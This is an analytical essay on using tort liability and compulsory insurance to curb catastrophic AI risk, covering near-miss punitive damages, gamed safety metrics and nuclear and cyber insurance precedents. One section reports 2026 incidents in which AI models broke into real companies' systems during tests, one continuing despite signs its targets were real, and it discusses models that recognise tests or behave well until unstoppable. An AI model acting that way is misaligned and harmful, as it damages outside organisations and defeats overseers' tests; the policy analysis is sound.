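A court cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system, but it can make the developer pay for a near miss, a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe or that indicates the risk of one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed adding the expected cost of the catastrophe to the damages for such accidents, as punitive damages that would not require malice or recklessness.

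Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces patients into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, and each patient would receive an equal share of it, another $20 million.

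### The formula

Weil's forum post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

- $N$ is the expected uninsurable harm, which is harm too large for the developer or any insurer to pay for, or that leaves no court to award damages. The jury estimates it as a reasonable person would have done when the developer trained or deployed the model, using what the developer knew or should have known.
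- $C_P$ is the plaintiff's own loss.
- $C_T$ is the total payable harm that the developer could expect its conduct to cause.
- $E_P$ is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the large risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the large risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
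- $E_A$ is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in uninsurable harm, so the expected uninsurable harm, $N$, is $1 billion a year. The model also has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing a related accident that the developer can pay for. The loss from one accident is 20 times the expected yearly loss, so $C_P/C_T$ is 20. With only one kind of accident, $E_P$ equals $E_A$ and the last term is 1. The charge per accident is therefore $20 billion, and the developer expects to pay $1 billion a year, which equals $N$.

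Weil uses $C_T$ inconsistently, first defining it as expected harm but later describing estimating it as working out how much harm the system has actually done. On the second reading, $C_P/C_T$ would be 1, the charge would be $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $50 million a year. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because a $2 billion award covers a $2 billion risk only if the accident was certain to happen.

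### Estimating a risk that never happened

Juries would hear experts from both sides and settle on a figure, much as they do now for pain and suffering. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that accidents related to the large risk may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates would be improvised and vary widely. A developer facing such awards might decide that its money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety work. Trout would prefer that the government charge developers a fee for the risk in advance.

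In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that jury awards can be inaccurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is true only if the developer can pay the largest awards. If the correct award were $20 billion and juries were equally likely to award $5 billion or $35 billion, the average award would be correct. But a developer with only $20 billion couldn't pay the larger award in full, so it would pay $12.5 billion on average.

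Weil also replies that any policy on AI risk relies on an estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury makes its estimate after a failure that provides evidence about the risk. But a jury has to choose a specific number, while a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate. For example, to decide whether to require a $100 million precaution that would halve the risk, a regulator only needs to know whether the expected harm is above $200 million.

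The economist Robin Hanson suggested a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with the number of dangerous features from a set list that an accident involves. Weil told Filan that the list seemed arbitrary and that some items, such as whether a system improves itself, do not have yes-or-no answers. Weil would accept a formula written into a statute if juries could estimate its terms more easily. Developers could plan more confidently around a fixed list, but they could also learn which features to avoid to keep damages low.

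Weil proposes estimating $N$ from evaluations of the model. One set would estimate the probability that the model could bring about a particular catastrophe, and another the probability that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from each path to catastrophe would give a minimum figure for $N$. Regulators' surrogate metrics come from the same kinds of test, so a gamed score could also reduce the damages. If the score led the jury to put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the charge would fall from $20 billion to $2 billion. Independent testers could retest the model after the accident, when the developer would find it harder to choose the test, but a model that detects tests could make those results misleading too.

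### Legal and financial limits on the award

A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million where compensatory damages were $1 million. It said few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. If the accident in the example caused a loss of $100 million, the $20 billion charge would be 200 times the compensation, the same ratio as in Weil's clinical trial. A court that allowed nine times the compensation would award $900 million, and the developer would expect to pay $45 million a year for $1 billion of expected harm.

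The U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes allowed juries to consider harm that did not happen. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and those people would include almost everyone harmed by an AI catastrophe.

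Weil told Filan that a statute announcing the charge in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that defendants should have fair notice. Weil does not expect judges to make the change, and says legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they reform tort law. The proposal therefore probably needs a new statute, which would still have to survive Supreme Court review.

The award could also bankrupt the developer. Even so, a near-miss charge would be a much stronger incentive than liability for the catastrophe alone. A developer with $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing it in the catastrophe, an expected loss of $20 million a year. The near-miss charge would raise its expected payments to $1 billion a year. A developer with $5 billion could pay only a quarter of the charge. But if related accidents happened every other year on average, the charge per accident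 would be only $2 billion, which it could afford.

Courts would also need to decide which harms count as uninsurable. The original paper set the threshold at $1 trillion, but Weil told Filan that insurance policies seem to stop at around $10 billion. Weil would now start with a low threshold and raise it for developers that prove they can insure more. The lower threshold is much better because, at $1 trillion, a $500 billion catastrophe would add nothing to $N$ even though no developer could pay for it.

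### Catastrophes without near misses

If a catastrophe comes without any smaller accident first, the developer never pays the charge. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the proposal would not reduce such risks. The developer's incentive to be careful depends on whether it expects near misses. Weil told Filan that near misses need not be common, or even happen, if the developer thinks one is likely to come before the catastrophe. Weil adds that even if one model would cause no smaller accident before a catastrophe, a very similar one might, so a developer would still have reason to be careful.

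That reply is good for misuse, because many criminals of varying skill would try to use the same model, and the less skilled ones would probably cause smaller accidents. It is weaker for a model that deliberately behaves well until nobody can stop it, because small changes to such a model might not make it act sooner.

### Near misses as a new surrogate

A court cannot wait for the catastrophe, so near misses stand in for it. That makes them a surrogate metric too, and a developer can game them. It could train its model not to repeat the lies that led to lawsuits, while leaving the model just as likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher. It could also withdraw the model from hospitals, where injured patients sue, and keep selling it to customers whose accidents are harder to trace.

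In the example, suppose the developer can spend $100 million a year to halve the chance of a payable accident without changing the chance of catastrophe. Real safety work would halve both chances but cost $400 million a year. The totals below add the expected punitive damages to these costs.

| | No extra precautions | Suppressing accidents | Real safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $0 | $100 million | $400 million |
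| Yearly chance of an accident | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| Expected uninsurable harm | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Developer's total, charge fixed at $20 billion | $1,000 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| Developer's total, charge recalculated | $1,000 million | $1,100 million | $900 million |

If the charge stays at $20 billion, suppressing accidents is $300 million cheaper than real safety but does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula would correct this if the jury applied it perfectly. If the developer halves only the accidents, $C_T$ also halves, so the charge doubles to $40 billion and the developer still expects to pay $1 billion a year in punitive damages. Weil notes that reducing payable harm alone would not lower the expected punitive damages unless the developer eliminated it.

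But the jury would have to tell the last two columns apart. Both developers have the same accident record, yet one should pay $40 billion per accident and the other $20 billion. The difference depends entirely on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which regulators could not observe either. If the jury charged both developers $20 billion, suppression would be the cheapest choice. If it charged both $40 billion, real safety would cost $1.4 billion in total, and the developer would do better to take no extra precautions.

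Even if a jury knew the true risk, a developer with $20 billion could pay at most $20 billion for an accident, so suppression would again cost it $600 million in total. Real safety would be cheaper than suppression only if the developer had more than $32 billion. Suppressing accidents further would make the problem worse, because if they became ten times rarer while the large risk stayed the same, the correct charge would be $200 billion.

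Weil conceded in an online comment that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. He also told Filan that this was "a failure mode I'm worried about". His answer in the comment was to put heavy weight on the elasticity.

The weight helps when there are several kinds of accident. Suppose a model sometimes deceives people and sometimes miscalculates a dose, and each kind of accident has a 1 in 40 yearly chance and causes the same loss. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1, and those against miscalculation 0.2. Under the formula, the developer would pay about $33 billion for a deception accident and $7 billion for a miscalculation, instead of $20 billion for either. If those charges stayed fixed, halving the chance of a miscalculation alone would save the developer about $83 million a year, a third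 of what it would save without the weight.

The weight does much less to stop a developer from suppressing the deception accidents. An accident's elasticity depends on which precaution the developer takes. Making the model more honest might reduce the risks of small accidents and of catastrophe equally, while training it to avoid a few particular lies might leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. A jury that assumed the developer would make the model more honest would set high damages, and the developer could then avoid much of them by training away only those few lies.

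In the comment, Weil ties the damages to the most cost-effective precautions against the accident. If suppression is the cheapest precaution, the elasticity is low. If there is only one kind of accident, the charge still stays at $20 billion, because $E_P$ and $E_A$ fall together. If the court multiplied the charge by $E_P$ alone, an elasticity of 0.2 would reduce it to $4 billion. The developer would then save less by suppressing accidents, but would pay for only a fifth of the expected uninsurable harm.

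The elasticity weight therefore helps identify which accidents deserve a large charge, but it is not enough to prevent gaming. Punitive damages for near misses could still be better than no charge for uninsurable harm, particularly where suppressing accidents is difficult or expensive. They would work best if investigators could examine the model itself after an accident and check whether the developer had fixed the cause.

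### The break-outs of 2026

In 2026, several companies' models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents may be near misses, because a model that attacks outsiders by mistake in a test might do something much worse elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

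Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' servers in May, during a test that the same security firm, Irregular, had set up. CNN reported in August that Meta had also confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing.

The losses seem to have been small:

| Model | What it did | Likely payable loss |
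|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and other credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records at one company | Investigation, repairs and warning users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Investigation and new credentials |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real | Investigation and repairs |
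| Gemini | Entered three companies' servers, reportedly without taking information | Investigation |

Anthropic said it was working with affected organisations to repair the damage, but gave no amount. If one victim lost $1 million, an award of nine times that loss would be $9 million, which would hardly affect a company with more than $100 billion.

To add a charge for uninsurable harm, a court would need to estimate the chance that the same fault could have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic found some evidence that would lower that estimate and some that would raise it. The models kept pursuing the exercise they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide what they had done. But Mythos 5 kept going despite strong signs that its targets were real. When researchers reran it from one point with more such signs, it said the target might be real in about 88% of runs,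 up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as before. It abandoned its original attack only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet.

Experts could disagree widely about what this implies. An expert who put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected harm of $100 million, while one who put it at 1 in 10 million would calculate $100,000. The developer's own view can also change quickly. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A jury that relied on the July account could have set the charge far too low.

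The court would also need to know how likely such accidents were. Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, about 1 in 23,500. That figure is a poor guide to the risk in a test with a working internet connection, because the review counted runs in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. Anthropic later found that the review had also missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one that led to the fourth incident. The court would then have to divide responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular.

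The elasticity would be especially hard to settle. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test networks had been isolated as intended. Isolation is sensible, and it would also help prevent a catastrophe that began during a test. But the model would be just as reckless after release, when other safeguards would have to prevent the harm.

Changing the model itself might reduce both risks. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside the simulation. A court would choose a low elasticity if it based the figure on network isolation, and a higher one if it based it on better training. Anthropic says it is working on both, but under a near-miss charge, isolating the networks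 would be enough to stop these accidents and the payments for them.

A victim also has to know about a near miss before it can sue. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Lowenstein, a law firm that advises companies on AI, points out that the party that caused each incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google kept its incidents quiet for months.

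A $20 billion charge would give a developer a strong reason not to search its records for break-ins that nobody else had noticed. The law could require developers to search and report, but the penalty for hiding an accident would have to be very large. If a developer thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught hiding a $20 billion accident, it would expect reporting to be cheaper only if the total bill for being caught were above $200 billion.

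## Can compulsory insurance make the developer pay in advance?

A developer pays near-miss damages only after an accident, but it pays an insurance premium even if nothing goes wrong. If the law required frontier developers to buy insurance before releasing a model, they would have to pay for the risk in advance, and a developer with few assets could no longer ignore losses larger than its wealth. Whether this would stop developers from gaming their tests depends on the insurer's ability to tell a gamed score from a genuine one.

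### Premiums in the running example

An insurer has to charge at least as much as it expects to pay out. In the running example, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, full cover for the $20 billion disaster would cost about $20 million after real safety work and $200 million after gaming. The safety work itself costs $100 million and gaming costs $10 million, so a developer with only $1 billion in assets would pay a total of $120 million if it did the safety work and $210 million if it gamed the metric. A developer that could pay for the whole disaster would face the same expected totals under full liability.

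These premiums assume that the insurer knows which developer did the work. If the insurer relies on the score that the regulator sees, both developers look equally safe and pay the same premium.

| How the insurer sets the premium | Real safety, total | Gaming, total |
|---|---|---|
| From the true risk | $120 million | $210 million |
| From the test score, which it believes | $120 million | $30 million |
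| At the average for all developers, if half of them game | $210 million | $120 million |

When both developers pay the same premium, gaming the test costs $90 million less than real safety work, just as it did under the regulator's test alone. A developer with $1 billion would have gamed the test without insurance too, so the main change is that its victims get paid. But a developer with $20 billion would have done the real safety work to protect its own money, and full insurance removes that reason. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A badly priced mandate could therefore lead companies to game the test when liability alone would have deterred them.

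The insurer does not have to be right every time. Suppose it recognises gaming with probability $d$ before it sells the policy, and otherwise charges $20 million. In millions of dollars, the gaming developer's expected total is

$$30 + 180d$$

This exceeds the $120 million cost of real safety if $d$ is above 50%. A court judging negligence had to recognise gaming 45% of the time, but it would have the disaster as evidence. An insurer has to judge before any disaster, although it can refuse to sell a policy until the developer opens its records.

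Insurance also makes the developer's payment depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. A developer that put the chance of disaster after gaming the metric at 0.4% instead of 1% would still have to pay $200 million if its insurer knew the true risk. Trout argued in 2024 that insurance would counter the winner's curse by replacing a very uncertain later cost with a certain present one.

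However, the winner's curse can reappear among insurers. If five insurers disagree about the risk and the lowest estimate is 0.4%, the insurer that made it will offer cover for $80 million and win the customer. Gaming then costs $90 million in total and is again cheaper than real safety. Insurers usually charge extra when a risk is uncertain, and Trout interprets this as a habit they learned to avoid the winner's curse.

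Annual premiums do less to correct managers' short-term thinking. If the risk lasts ten years, a manager who leaves after four will count only 40% of the cost. The law could solve this by making the developer buy all ten years of cover when it releases the model, if any insurer would commit for that long.

### Leaving part of the loss with the developer

Insurers commonly limit moral hazard with a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays. If the insurer cannot recognise gaming, the deductible in the running example would have to exceed $10 billion to make real safety cheaper than gaming, and a developer with $5 billion could not pay that.

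According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance that starts only when the developer has used up all its own assets. Such insurance can help without creating new moral hazard, because the developer still risks everything it owns. For a developer with $15 billion, the insurer would cover the last $5 billion of the disaster. Even if the insurer charged the same premium for honest and gamed tests, the developer would still risk its own $15 billion, so gaming would cost it $45 million more than real safety. For a developer with $5 billion, accurate premiums would make real safety cheaper than gaming, while inaccurate ones would leave its incentives as weak as they were without insurance.

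It would also exempt the richest developers from insuring against a $20 billion disaster, because they could pay for the damage themselves. Trout thinks insurers should be involved anyway, since overconfidence and the race for market share affect rich companies too. Whether to exempt these developers depends on whether their errors in judging the risk would do more harm than insurers' errors in judging them.

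### Insurers as private regulators

Besides setting a price, an insurer can refuse to insure a developer that lacks certain safeguards, inspect the company during the policy, and refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives examples from older industries. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and American car insurers later paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

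Insurers do these things because, once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent adds to their profit. An insurer with many customers may also gain more from research than any one customer would. If one AI developer pays to discover a better way of detecting deceptive models, its competitors can copy the method for free. An insurer that covers all the developers benefits each time one adopts it.

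Unlike a regulator's staff, an insurer loses money when it believes a gamed score. If the insurer in the running example mistakes a gaming developer for a careful one, it collects $20 million for a risk worth $200 million, so it has good reason to spend many millions of dollars on its own tests and inspections. If the policy paid at most $50 million, the same mistake would cost the insurer only $450,000 on average, which would not pay for much expert inspection.

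A clause cancelling the insurance if the developer gamed its tests would strongly deter a company with $20 billion, because the company would have to pay for the disaster itself. But if a company with $1 billion lost its cover, its victims would lose most of their compensation. A mandate could instead require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover what it could from the developer.

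The evidence that insurance reduces harm is mixed. In the studies Trout collects, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes led firms to pollute more, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, by contrast, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout expects compensation funds like this one to produce the worst moral hazard, because a careful company pays the same tax as a careless one.

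### The nuclear precedent

American law already requires operators of commercial nuclear plants to insure against a rare disaster. Private insurers would not cover the plants in the 1950s, and electricity companies largely refused to build them without cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radioactive material, so their liability is in effect strict. Claims go to the operator and its insurance even if a supplier caused the accident, and the Act caps total liability.

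Each nuclear reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. If an accident costs more than that, every owner of a large reactor has to contribute, including owners with no connection to the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the scheme.

| Source of money for one accident | Amount |
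|---|---|
| The site's private insurance | $500 million |
| Up to $158 million from each of 95 reactors | about $15 billion |
| A possible surcharge of 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor | about $750 million |
| Total | a little over $16 billion |

The owners pay their contributions in yearly instalments, and the government adjusts the maximum for inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society. If the money runs out, Congress must consider whether victims need further relief.

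Reactor owners pay yearly premiums in advance for the $500 million policy, but they contribute to the other $15 billion only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the law divides these contributions equally among the large reactors, so the owner of the reactor that failed pays no more per reactor than the other owners.

In the running example, equal sharing would weaken the incentive to do real safety work. Suppose five developers, each with more than $20 billion, agreed to split the cost of any disaster equally. A developer's expected share of the cost of its own disaster would be $40 million if it gamed its test and $4 million if it did the real safety work. In total, gaming would cost it $50 million and real safety work $104 million. Gaming would also add $144 million to the other four developers' combined expected losses, so they would have a strong reason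 to find out whether the fifth had gamed its test.

American reactor owners inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends inspectors to plants and shares the best practices they find. When one company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Owners have a financial reason to cooperate because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO.

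Shared liability alone did not create this system. Congress added the shared contributions in 1975, but Trout points out that the owners did not set up a mutual or an effective inspection body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers might also wait for a disaster before inspecting one another, unless a law made them pay premiums in advance.

The owners' liability insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants it covers. It uses the results to calculate an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. These ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with INPO's safety index. This agreement suggests the inspectors notice similar things, but it is weak evidence that they notice everything important. Davis-Besse, for example, was part of this system when acid ate through its reactor lid.

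Insurers may still have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years, whereas the main government study of the 1970s had estimated one every 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Premiums also cover expenses and a margin for uncertainty, so part of the insurers' greater accuracy may have come from caution.

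Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants fell more than tenfold, and Trout credits insurers with much of the fall. Their contribution is hard to separate from the NRC's because both inspected the same plants over the same years. The insurers have also stayed cautious about how much they cover. After inflation, the largest policy American Nuclear Insurers sells is not much bigger than it was in 1957.

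### How the scheme would have to change for AI

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, doubts that Price-Anderson would transfer directly to AI. A nuclear accident happens at one known place, and one agency supervises all the plants. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and many other companies would have helped deploy the model. Lawyers could spend years arguing over whether those losses counted as a single catastrophe.

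A mandate that applied only to frontier developers would avoid some of this difficulty, because they are few and easy to identify. But their small number would also make each developer's share large. To raise $15 billion after a disaster, five developers would each have to pay $3 billion, compared with the $158 million due for each reactor. A disaster that turned customers and investors against AI could also weaken all five just when they had to pay.

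A July 2026 report by Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance startup, and co-authors from insurers and AI developers outlines a version of the nuclear scheme. According to CSIS, private insurers would provide about $500 million of cover, and the AI industry would then finance a fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. The federal government would backstop both.

### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

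In December 2025, Trout set out a general test for when insurance reduces harm. The first step is to ask what stops companies from taking enough care. If liability and the market work well, insurance can only add moral hazard. The second step is to ask whether insurers would reduce the risk enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

For frontier AI, Trout sees the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. Customers who get bad answers can leave, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent ordinary faults, but much less reason to spend money preventing a rare disaster that hurts strangers.

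On the second step, Trout expects insurers to work hardest when they sell a few very large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Competition can discourage careful inspection, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Specialised insurers and mutuals tend to do better because they know the industry, and a mutual's customers own the company and so keep the savings.

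These considerations lead Trout to reject a broad insurance requirement for AI and recommend a narrow one.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Size of policy | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
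| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Not allowed |

The ban on subsidiaries matters because large companies often own an insurer, called a captive, that covers only them. A developer that paid its premium to its own captive would be moving money within the company, and the captive's managers would answer to the people whose tests they were supposed to question. Trout would also require insurers to have a high rating for financial strength, which would help avoid the problem with West Virginia's mining bonds, whose guarantor might not have been able to pay.

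Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Trout expects that no insurer would sell a policy much above $500 million alone. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint insurer if the developers did not. Trout prefers a mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess models.

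Trout now works for AIUC, an insurance company that would probably gain from such a mandate, but completed the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

### What a $2 billion policy would change

The premium on a $2 billion policy would do little by itself to discourage gaming. In the running example, an accurate premium would be $2 million after real safety work and $20 million after gaming. If a developer with $5 billion in assets bought this policy and remained liable for the rest of the disaster, its total expected cost would be $107 million with real safety work and $80 million with gaming. Gaming would still be cheaper, though by $27 million instead of $45 million.

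The high prices insurers quote could make a bigger difference. At 10% of the maximum payout, the policy would cost $200 million a year. If the insurer charged only 7%, or $140 million, to a developer that had done real safety work, that developer would spend a total of $245 million over one year, compared with $260 million if it had gamed the metric. This discount would exceed the difference in expected payouts, so an insurer would offer it only if the law required it or if the insurer was very unsure how bad a careless developer might be.

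A policy of this size would also do little damage if the insurer were easy to fool. A developer with $20 billion would still have $18 billion of its own at risk, so it would save $72 million by doing the real safety work even if that work did not lower its premium. The stronger argument for Trout's mandate is therefore that it would give a well-funded outsider the right to inspect developers and refuse them cover. A frontier developer that could not release its model without insurance would have to meet the insurer's conditions whatever the premium.

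A mutual's members would have mixed motives for using that power. Each developer would want the mutual to catch the others gaming their tests, because it would have to share the cost of any disaster they caused. But the developers might also agree on easy tests that let them all release models sooner. And because they compete, they may not want one another's engineers examining unreleased models. Trout replies that no single developer would control the board. That protects the mutual from one careless member, but it doesn't help if all the members prefer weak oversight.

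The insurer's incentives also depend on the type of liability. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its payouts by helping developers look careful in court, perhaps with the same gamed scores that satisfied the regulator. A single insurer covering the whole industry might oppose better safety methods, because courts would then expect all its customers to use them. Strict liability removes most of these incentives, and Trout thinks insurance would work best with it. Combining strict liability with compulsory insurance would bring back Geistfeld's objection about paying twice to insure the same loss, though limiting the mandate to catastrophes would reduce that cost.

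### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent than nuclear insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurance did little to make customers more secure. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data on how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, which made past claims a poor guide to future ones. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

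Insurers also struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones. They usually relied on a long questionnaire, which often failed to show whether a company had set up its protections properly. Many kept using questionnaires because closer inspection might annoy customers and send them to a competitor. Most based their premiums mainly on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little.

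If AI insurers worked this way, a developer that games its test would pay the same premium as a careful developer of the same size and save $90 million. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to assess than cybersecurity, because few insurers employ the necessary experts and there is little agreement on which safeguards work.

Cyber insurance sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want investigators to record which protections were missing, because victims might use the information in court. An AI insurer could similarly advise a developer not to investigate whether its model had behaved well only during tests.

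Trout agrees that all this can happen but thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have come to require the same protections, such as a second form of identification at login. An AI insurer could run its own test attacks on a model before selling a policy, which is much cheaper than testing how a reactor fails.

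Testing by the insurer works well for faults that an outside tester can reproduce. It works less well for a model that recognises tests, because such a model could mislead the insurer as easily as the regulator. The insurer would have an advantage only if it could design tests the model did not recognise, or study how the model worked internally.

Trout also defends crude premiums, such as those based on a company's size. Cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, even though two major attacks that year caused insured losses of about $3 billion. Premiums based on size can therefore cover total losses, and they make it more expensive to expand a risky business. If an AI developer's premium rose with its number of users, each wider release would raise its bill. That would give the developer a reason to limit how widely it releases a model, but no reason to avoid gaming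 the test beforehand, and insurers could profit even if every developer gamed its scores.

The nuclear and cyber cases differ in ways that support a narrow mandate. The specialised nuclear insurer has few customers and a near-monopoly on compulsory cover, so it can insist on inspections. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers who can go elsewhere. Frontier AI developers are few, like reactor owners, but an AI insurer may have to assess a new model every few months, whereas nuclear insurers had decades to learn about reactors that changed little.

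### How much could insurers cover?

The largest single liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars at most. A company would have to combine several to reach Trout's limit of about $20 billion, just enough to cover the disaster in the running example. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, but that money also has to back their policies on homes, cars and businesses.

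Larger disasters would exceed this capacity. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) support compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, but warn that an AI failure in critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a $200 billion disaster had the same probabilities as the disaster in the running example, accurate premiums for $20 billion of cover would reflect only a tenth of the expected harm. The rest would matter to a developer only as far as its own assets were at stake, unless the state or investors provided more cover.

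Trout proposed in 2024 that the law should cap developers' liability, as it does for nuclear operators, to keep insurance affordable. A cap below the running example's $10 billion break-even would make gaming the metric cheaper than real safety, no matter how rich the developer was or how accurately its insurer set the premium. Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, but insurers could cover only about a tenth of that.

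### The insurance market in 2026

Frontier developers can buy far less cover than the $20 billion loss in the running example. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, or 1.5% of that loss. Even if the insurer could perfectly distinguish gaming from real safety work, an accurate premium for that policy would be only $2.7 million lower for a developer that did the real work. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

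Insurers are also removing AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. In April, The Information reported that state regulators were approving more than 80% of insurers' requests to use AI exclusions. By August, more than 60 groups of insurers had made such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose cover for a claim because a lawyer mentioned AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to.

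These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, not the developers of frontier models. They could still matter for liability as a backstop, because a business harmed by a model might have no insurance of its own and depend entirely on suing the developer. Even without these exclusions, existing policies offer little protection against catastrophes. Trout says they almost certainly exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

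New AI insurance policies have low limits. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC requires customers to meet its own safety standard for AI agents and has outside testers check them every three months. This is closer to private regulation than a questionnaire is, but the standard is another surrogate metric that customers could game. The insurer would lose money if they did, but no more than $50 million per customer.

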